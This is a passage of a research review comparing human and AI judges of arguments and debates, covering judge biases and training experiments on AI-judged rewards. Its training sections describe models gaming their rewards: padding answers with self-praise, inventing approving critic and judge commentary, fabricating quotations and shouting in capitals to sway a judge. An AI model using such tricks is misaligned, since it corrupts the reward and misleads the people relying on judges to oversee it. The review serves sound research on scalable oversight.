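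Models agreed with people about equally poorly on claims of fact (28% of the posts), value (45%) and policy (27%). The researchers sorted the posts this way to test whether agreement would be highest on questions of fact and lowest on questions of value, where there is no right answer to converge on.

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both models and posters. But posters were more often persuaded by replies that used different words from the original post, whereas models favored replies that used similar ones. This is worrying if the models were rewarding replies for being on the same subject as the post, because an argument can be on the same subject and still be irrelevant. Shared words are only a crude sign of a shared subject, though, since a reply that answers the post point by point will also repeat many of its words.

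Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded posters 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time. Only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the figures are rough. The models gave more weight than posters did to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience.

The study has no human baseline for the task it set the models. Each human answer came from the poster, who knew things about their own beliefs that they hadn't posted. Another person guessing from the same text might also be right only 59% of the time. The models agreed with each other much more than with the posters, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that models share a way of judging. They may be right, but any group of outsiders without the poster's private knowledge could show the same pattern.

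### Labels on identical text

Nahar and colleagues tested whether labels saying who wrote a comment affect ratings of its logic, which they clearly shouldn't. They asked 505 people to rate 32 comments on news stories for logical accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. Some participants read that a human had written the comments, some that an AI had, and some that one had assisted the other, while a control group saw no label. People with AI assistance had actually written all of them. Three models rated the same comments with the same labels.

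People rated fallacious comments much higher when the comments were labeled as written by a human, with or without AI assistance, although authorship has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The average rating was 2.40 with no label, 3.35 with the human label, and 3.37 with "human with AI assistance." The labels "AI" and "AI with human assistance" left ratings close to the unlabeled average. None of the labels had much effect on ratings of comments without fallacies.

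The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. Nahar and colleagues conclude that this bias is mainly a human weakness, and on their material it was. But a judge can ignore labels and still be poor at spotting fallacies:

| Judge | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | about 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "written by human" | about 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
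| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The figure of 3.84 is the average for people across all five conditions. People separated good comments from bad ones better than any of the three models when there was no label, but worse than all of them when the label was misleading. The participants had just read an introduction to fallacies, so people who hadn't might do worse.

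People and models also missed different fallacies. People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, which are faults of reasoning. Models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition, whose premises usually don't bear on the conclusion. For example, a practice being traditional is seldom a reason to think it is safe. This is one of the few hints from a matched study that models may be worse than people at noticing irrelevance in particular. The evidence is weak because the models were strict about "appeals to worse problems," which are also usually irrelevant, and each participant saw only two examples of each fallacy.

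*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found the opposite pattern for labels, which affected models more than people. People and models chose which of two passages, one written by an AI and one by a human, better captured a literary style. With truthful labels, people chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time. When the labels were swapped, they chose it 61.5% of the time, a rise of 13.7 points. For the AI models, the rise was 34.3 points. The usual measure of a shift towards the treated side would halve these differences, to about 7 points for people and 17 for models. Models still favoured the human label when the other label was "an award-winning AI."

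So labels can influence AI judges. The two studies may have found different results because their tasks differed. A label can easily change a judge's choice between two passages of similar quality, especially on a matter of taste, but it may have less influence when the judge rates the logic of one comment at a time. The models tested may also have differed in their sensitivity to labels.

### Sympathy and the order of evidence

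Two studies of court cases varied how sympathetic one of the parties was, which the law treats as irrelevant. In *Judge AI*, a sympathetic defendant had influenced human judges' decisions but didn't influence GPT's. GPT's explanations often mentioned the defendant's good qualities but dismissed them as irrelevant. The researchers then told GPT that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It still didn't favour sympathetic defendants, and it voted against the sympathetic outcome more often than it had without the instruction.

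The researchers call GPT's approach naive formalism, since human judges may have good reasons to temper the law. For a judge of debates, though, ignoring a litigant's charm is desirable. The result after the instruction is less reassuring, because mentioning sympathy shouldn't push the verdict in either direction if sympathy is irrelevant.

Human judges may not be swayed by sympathy in every kind of case. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT and human judges on a dispute over an accident and found that sympathy had no significant effect on either. GPT followed the law every time, while the human judges often didn't. Something other than sympathy must have led them to depart from it, and the researchers found signs of an aversion to legal caps.

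Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, varied the order of evidence instead. They reused six simplified Polish criminal cases from an earlier experiment with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. People and models read both and rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. Some also gave a rating halfway through, after the first passage. The order of the passages says nothing about whether the defendant did it, but everyone gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last:

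| Judge | Effect of order, one rating | Effect of order, with a halfway rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.84 | +1.77 |
| GPT-4o | +1.23 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.23 | +0.60 |

These are differences between raw averages, which don't adjust for slight differences in the mix of cases. GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to order than people were, and GPT-4o was at least as sensitive as people.

The halfway rating affected people and GPT-4o differently, although their results in the last column are almost identical. It made people give more weight to whichever passage they read last. Their guilt ratings fell from 4.54 to 4.00 when the exonerating passage came last and rose from 5.38 to 5.77 when the incriminating one did. It made GPT-4o more inclined to find people guilty regardless of the order, raising its ratings by 0.70 and 1.27 points respectively.

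A fix that works for human judges may fail for AI judges, and vice versa. Bessis and colleagues told the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their ratings. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about a third of a point, but no instruction removed it.

### Arguments written by AI

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of arguments, rather than labels or the order of evidence. The researchers gave people and 17 models the same short arguments and measured how far their opinions moved. The questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, came from tests of common sense. Judges rated from 1 to 5 how plausible an answer was, either on its own or with an argument by GPT-4o for it, against it, or both. Because GPT-4o might favour its own writing,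 the researchers reported OpenAI's models separately. The table averages the study's results for two sets of questions.

| Material added | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for a correct answer | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Argument against a correct answer | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Argument against a wrong answer | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |
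| Both arguments, correct answer | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.34 |
| Both arguments, wrong answer | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.26 |

An argument for a wrong answer shifted models' ratings about twice as much as people's. More surprisingly, people found a correct answer less plausible after reading an argument in its favour (top row). Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible," readers infer that it is only plausible. This fits the idea that people expect whatever they hear to have a point. A more mundane explanation is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different people, who may have been a little more generous to correct answers.

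Supporting arguments changed models' ratings more than people's, but a larger change doesn't necessarily mean a judge is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without arguments, both people and OpenAI's models rated correct answers about 1.9 points higher than wrong ones. When every answer came with a supporting argument, the gap shrank to 1.0 for people and 1.2 for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models rated all answers higher than before, while people rated wrong answers higher and right ones lower. For the other models, the gap fell from about 1.2 to 0.7.

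Seeing both arguments didn't restore the gap for any group of judges. The gap was 1.2 for people, 1.1 for OpenAI's models and 0.6 for the other models. Neither argument included a reply to the other, so this wasn't quite a debate. The judges also already knew the answers fairly well, so the arguments could confuse them more than inform them.

All of these arguments addressed the answer they accompanied, so the experiment varied the direction of relevant arguments, not their relevance.

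### The same debates, judged by people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people and models as judges of full debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

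Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three rounds, each writing up to 100 words per round. They wrote simultaneously, so neither could reply to the other until the next round. Judges chose a statement and gave their confidence both before and after the debate.

The study divided 507 human participants among five conditions. The main result comes from only one condition, in which each person answered a question, read a debate, and answered the question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), which is consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. In the consultancy condition, where a single AI argued for one statement, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%).

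The debate group began well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, while the other four groups began between 50% and 52%. Some of its improvement was therefore probably regression to the mean. If the group had 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for its final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so it may not have ended up much better than guessing.

Two other groups also read a debate about the claim they were judging and then discussed it. They gained 11 and 4 points from the debate, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The last group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. It scored 58.4%, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. All four groups improved, so debate probably helped people, but 16 points is likely an overestimate.

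### Different starting points

The AI judges already knew most of the answers:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

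Carro and colleagues found that debate improved most AI judges less than it improved people, but they did not find that AI judges made more mistakes. After the debate, even Claude Sonnet 4 was 21 points more accurate than people.

A judge that starts at 93% accuracy can't gain 16 points, so it helps to compare the share of errors that debate removed. Debate cut GPT-5.2's error rate by more than a third, from 15.1% to 9.6%, and people's by a little over a quarter, from 58.7% to 42.4%. By this measure, debate helped GPT-5.2 more than it helped people.

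The drops in accuracy are more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in debate could be due to chance, but its accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, lost nearly 25 points and ended up no better than random guessing. Many of its answers were correct before the debaters' arguments changed them.

To give the models a starting point more like people's, Carro and colleagues also told them what to believe about each general topic. Half of these beliefs were true, and the false half implied the wrong answer to the specific question. All five proprietary models then started with an accuracy between 50% and 54%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, slightly above people's final accuracy, while the other three hardly changed. The paper's title is too sweeping, because two of the five models corrected themselves about as well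 as people did.

The instructions also make the three failures hard to interpret. They told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief might have found the debate unconvincing, or it might have been playing its assigned role. GPT-5.2's results suggest the second explanation. Debate improved its accuracy when it had no assigned belief, but the same debates lowered its accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was assigned a false belief, although it presumably still knew most of the answers.

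### Panels of people and panels of models

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of several people. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, again with assigned beliefs, gained about three percentage points in accuracy from debate under either kind of voting, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Making them discuss the question until they agreed lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

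The copies tended to give in to the majority. In discussions that didn't require agreement, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, this reversed, to 18.7% and 25.8%. (The mixed panels also had varied demographic profiles, so the mix of models may not be the whole reason.)

Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right, because they are likely to share errors. A copy that changes its answer to match two others may be giving far too much weight to their agreement, which is barely relevant. People who all read the same newspaper could make the same mistake, but the human groups in this study showed no sign of it.

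### When models imitate people

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) got a better result for AI judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Two GPT-4o debaters argued about 121 claims related to COVID-19 and could cite reference sources. The 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, could question the debaters between rounds. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 60.0%.

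With no special instructions, GPT-4o was as accurate after debate as people were, at 69.8%. The researchers then gave it personas based on the human judges, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. This raised its accuracy to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

Adopting a persona made the model more accurate after debate, which is odd because the persona might well be a sceptic. The default judge agreed with the human judge in 67.9% of debates and the judge with personas in 66.1%, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from imitating people more closely. In consultancy, though, personas raised GPT-4o's agreement with human judges from 52.2% to 64.7%.

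Rahman and colleagues' models may have done better than Carro and colleagues' because their assigned beliefs had less bearing on the answer. Carro and colleagues assigned false beliefs that came close to dictating the wrong answer, whereas a persona that doubts the value of masks could still judge a specific claim comparing two types of mask either way. Neither method reproduces what happens when a person who really holds a belief hears a good argument against it.

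The debates in this study probably contained little irrelevant persuasion. Two AI models checked the transcripts for various tactics and found that debaters mostly presented conflicting evidence and rarely told stories, built rapport or appealed to empathy.

### More errors, different errors, different reasons

AI judges could make more errors than people, make the same number but on different items, or make errors for different reasons. Few of the studies provide evidence on all three.

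| Study | What varied | More errors by AI judges? | On different items? | For different reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debatable Intelligence* | Who or what wrote the speech | No correct scores to check against | Rankings were similar | Unclear |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing; the replies were real | Unclear without other people's guesses | Unclear | Suggestive: different cues predicted persuasion |
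| Nahar and colleagues | Source label, presence of a fallacy | Depends on the label | Yes, by type of fallacy | Yes: labels swayed only people |
| *The human-authorship halo* | Source label | Larger label bias | Unclear | No: same bias, but stronger |
| *Judge AI* | Sympathy | Less swayed by sympathy | Unclear | Yes |
| *Silicon Formalism* | Sympathy, legal rules | Fewer departures from the law | Unclear | Not through sympathy |
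| Bessis and colleagues | Order of evidence, halfway rating | GPT-5.2 less biased, GPT-4o not | Unclear | Yes, for the halfway rating |
| Palta and colleagues | Arguments for and against | Moved further, but not clearly less accurate | Unclear | Suggestive |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate or consultancy, assigned beliefs | Fewer, except with assigned beliefs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate or consultancy, personas | No | Partly | Unclear |

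There is little evidence that AI judges make more errors than human judges. The better models often made fewer, especially when they already knew the answer. That advantage would shrink in the debates that matter most for oversight, where the judge doesn't know the answer and has to rely on the arguments.

Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often human and AI judges get the same cases wrong. After debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, the default GPT-4o judge was right 69.8% of the time, and they agreed in 67.9% of cases. If all three figures describe the same debates, both were wrong in about 14% of them. GPT-4o was therefore wrong in about 47% of the cases that people got wrong, compared with 30% if their errors had been unrelated, so the two shared some weaknesses. GPT-4o was right in the other 53% or so, but two people judging the same debate might differ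 just as much, so this doesn't show that models differ from people more than people differ from each other.

The best evidence that human and AI judges decide for different reasons comes from experiments that changed one thing and got different reactions from the two, such as those with the halfway ratings and those with the labels on news comments. Correlations are weaker evidence, and so is the partial mismatch between law graduates' ratings and AI verdicts in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*.

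The studies of labels, sympathy and the order of evidence varied something that shouldn't have counted, and neither people nor models were consistently better at resisting it. But labels and the order of evidence aren't arguments, and none of these studies gave people and models the same debate with and without an irrelevant argument. Liu and colleagues came closest, but the way they selected their debates rules out a fair comparison.

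## Training experiments: what models learn when an AI judge gives the reward

In the experiments so far, the arguments did not change in response to the judge's judgments. Training, however, repeatedly changes a model's answers to increase its reward. If the model tries enough different answers, some will exploit a weakness in the judge. An irrelevant remark that appears in 1% of answers at the start can therefore appear in nearly all of them by the end.

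### How a small bias grows

In a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces each one according to its *advantage*:

(the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes eight equally wrong answers. The judge gives seven of them 4 points and the eighth, which contains an irrelevant remark, 4.1. The eighth answer's advantage is about 2.6, and it would be the same if the remark had added a full point, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference. So even effects as small as those Hwang and colleagues measured can matter in training, though they matter much less when the answers differ in quality.

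Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with biases they chose. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with scores from an ordinary AI judge plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a particular feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a certain layout. Each of the eight runs paired one feature with one kind of task, either following instructions or answering health questions.

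In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Its total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The model that earned a bonus for self-praise on health questions scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark after training, down from 42.8 before. A model trained without any bonus scored 47.4.

The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers. On the instruction-following tasks, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones (an odds ratio of 1.09), and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers (an odds ratio of 0.53), and its exploitation began at step 478. If this pattern holds more widely, models will pick up irrelevant material fastest when it accompanies real improvements, which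 is also when it is hardest to notice.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to discover in the other two runs. The bonus was also large, because they counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. The experiment therefore shows how a model finds a bias, but it doesn't establish the smallest bias a model can find.

### When two judges agree

Developers without an answer key need another way to detect judge hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge to score the same answers during training and tracks the gap between the two scores. The gap stays the same if the training judge scores every answer half a point too high, but it widens if the judge overscores only answers with certain content and that content becomes more common.

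This works only if the second judge doesn't share the weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught several small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train other models. In a fixed test, agreement (α) with gpt-oss-120b was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first, and 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring.

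The judges performed about equally well on that test, but they had very different effects in training. Models trained with judges that didn't reason earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with the reasoning judge eventually earned high scores from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b.

A small Llama model earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had largely stopped doing what users asked and was instead assuring the reader that its responses were appropriate. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about this, but it still gave high scores. The Llama model also did well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, beating Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.

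An answer's praise for itself is irrelevant to the answer's quality. These answers also contained false claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the irrelevant praise. It still shows that a second AI judge's approval is weak evidence that a model has improved, even when that judge played no direct part in the training.

### Earlier training experiments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human feedback has a similar effect on people. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers, and argued that training had made the model better at convincing them of wrong answers. The paper is still widely cited, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made its training setup unrealistic and unusually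 easy to hack. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) got a more encouraging result when they trained a Llama 3 8B model to win debates against itself about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

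Their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, originally agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time, so they first retrained it on human verdicts. They also assigned each debater a side, so the experiment could show whether the judge chose better, but not whether a model learned to give better answers of its own.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used their solver and critic, two copies of one model, to test whether debate improves the answers themselves. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style maths problems with known answers, but kept the answer key out of training and used it only to measure progress. The model in training was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. They compared three setups:

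- **One speaker.** The judge sees only the solver's solution.
- **Two speakers.** The critic replies to the solution before the judge decides.
- **Three turns.** The solver also answers the critic.

In a fourth setup, the solver earned reward for matching the answer key. This gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses:

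(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but learns to make its solutions more convincing. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Correlation |
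|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The reward rises by a third without a single extra correct answer.

In the real experiment, the solver without a critic did worse than this. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

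Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the lone solver, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Two points is a small gain, but comparing peak accuracy favors the lone solver. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, and would probably train past that point.

The critic may not explain all of the improvement. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training could therefore explain some of the delay in judge hacking, though it less obviously explains the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge's performance stable.

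### What the lone solver learned to write

The lone solver learned to add commentary written as if it came from the judge or a critic, though no critic took part. About 90% of its solutions included such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes wrote that the problem itself was flawed.

In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters that afternoon. The solver answered 128, which is the number of possible sets of letters left over from the first seven. It assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch,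 or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, and counting these cases gives 704.

The solver then added a long commentary saying that the critic found no flaws and the judge followed the logic easily. The judge accepted the answer.

The solver made up the critic, so the critic's approval is no evidence for 128, though a real critic's approval would have been some. The claim that the judge finds the solution easy to follow is irrelevant even if true, because a wrong solution can also be easy to follow.

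The judge's instructions included a warning to ignore persuasive language, but this didn't prevent the wrong verdicts. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. The experiment doesn't show that the commentary caused these verdicts, though, because the solver was learning other tricks at the same time, including plausible mathematical shortcuts like the one about letter 9. Researchers could test whether the commentary mattered by deleting it from the solver's answers and having the judge read them again.

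Irrelevant remarks may have an advantage in training because a remark such as "the judge is convinced" can be reused on any problem, while a good argument about piles of letters won't help with geometry. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The solver that learned from the judge had a smaller gap in reward. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific.

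The solver hacked the judge even faster when the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, apparently because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness.

### What the critic learned to write

The solver didn't develop the same habits when it faced a critic, although it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. Such quibbles are often irrelevant to whether the answer is right. They sometimes won the critic a few of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority.

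The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

The critic is supposed to protect the judge from irrelevant persuasion, but it also learned to use it. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these trials. They had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, and even then the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution's "catastrophic" flaw.

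Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about some of this. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic's speeches, so a bad critique does harm only if it leads to the wrong reward. But the researchers admit that a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, so the solver might not be penalised for it.

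They also describe a similar experiment by another team, on easier problems that the solver had mostly mastered before training. The solver's accuracy still rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Answers can therefore improve while judging gets worse, at least for a while.

### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The lone solver hacked this judge sooner than the stronger one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, raising the solver's accuracy to nearly what it had achieved with the stronger judge and a critic. Adding the reply didn't help with the stronger judge.

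The speeches got worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations of its own. Most of the critic's bluffs were false rather than irrelevant. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematical details in the three-turn version than after the critic's speech alone. The two exaggerated speeches may have partly cancelled each other out, or the solver's reply may have led the judge to look at the solution again.

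A critic that can identify the correct answer can't necessarily persuade a judge of it easily. In another test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the answer being judged was right or wrong. This critic improved only slowly, although another critic, trained to give its own verdict, learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

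### When a critic improves the reward

A judge has little to gain from listening to a critic that is no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on coding and logic problems with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and also played the critic, which was free to agree or disagree. The weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

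The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of their F1 on right answers and on wrong ones. The last two columns show how often a judge did its own checking in a sample of cases where its verdict was correct.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
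| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the top row was only 7.3 points.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the difference came from the critic's relative accuracy, the judge's tendency to summarise, or better models doing better in general.

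In the three successful pairs, the critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points, without making them reject many more right ones. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to give more like it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

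Julian Michael, one of the researchers behind the 2024 self-play experiment, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, since it rewards judges for balanced verdicts and consultancy tends to make judges agree. He also said that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grading aid than an opponent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal replied in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that plain accuracy had also risen, by 8 to 11 points in the three pairs. They accepted that their debates weren't adversarial.

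That update adds three tests on maths, bringing the total to five successes out of eight. In one of the new successes, with gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.746 with a critic and 0.682 when the proposer defended its answer alone. But it scored 0.750 when it saw the solution without any arguments, so the critic seems only to have undone the damage from the proposer's extra arguments.

In the update, Elasky and colleagues are also less confident that judges were checking the critic's claims. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge often just accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. A judge like that benefits from an honest, capable critic even though it can't tell a relevant objection from an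 irrelevant one. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on these verdicts, so their results don't show what would happen once a critic learned to exploit such a judge.

### Questions without an answer key

Judge hacking is easy to measure in maths and code, and irrelevance is probably easier to spot there too. A comment about the judge doesn't belong in a proof, but in a medical answer, a true statement about the right disease can look helpful even if it is irrelevant to the patient.

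In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on open questions of this kind in medicine and science. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. A panel of three stronger models then checked the answers against the same criteria, but its verdicts didn't affect the reward.

The weaker of their two training judges, GPT-4o mini, had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training. As training went on, the whole panel rejected more of the criteria that this judge had just begun to count as met. The share rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

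In about 21% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge accepted an answer for being on the right broad topic, although it didn't make the specific claim that the criterion required. The model was therefore rewarded for topical relevance without real relevance. Training increased the number of these errors but didn't introduce a new kind, and their share hardly changed during training or between judges. The 21% is approximate because an AI model sorted the errors into types.

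The answers became less relevant even when the judge applied the criteria well. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained by the stronger judge with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged the answers as a whole. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness but 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

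These ratings came from AI judges, and the trained model's answers were much longer, so the lower relevance score may partly reflect a bias against length. The researchers also ran each setup only once. Still, the criteria used in training are a plausible explanation for the lower score. About 90% of their weight went to including something, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. Whoever writes the criteria can list the facts a good answer should contain but can't list every irrelevant fact a model might add.

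## Tests of remedies: screening, fact-checking, structured scoring and panels

Besides letting the judge hear an opposing debater, developers could protect it by screening arguments before it reads them, checking the debaters' facts, calculating each argument's strength from how the arguments attack one another, or using several judges. Only screening directly targets irrelevant arguments, and nobody appears to have tested it in AI debates. Fact-checking catches falsehoods, while structured scoring and panels have mainly made verdicts more consistent, which doesn't prevent judges from rewarding irrelevant arguments.

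### Screening arguments before the judge sees them

*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* argues that courts have long experience of which arguments mislead people, because trials are among the few high-stakes debates whose main aim is to find the truth. It lists American rules that restrict misleading evidence (Rule 403), character evidence, out-of-court statements, and attacks on a witness's credibility based on past convictions or religious beliefs.

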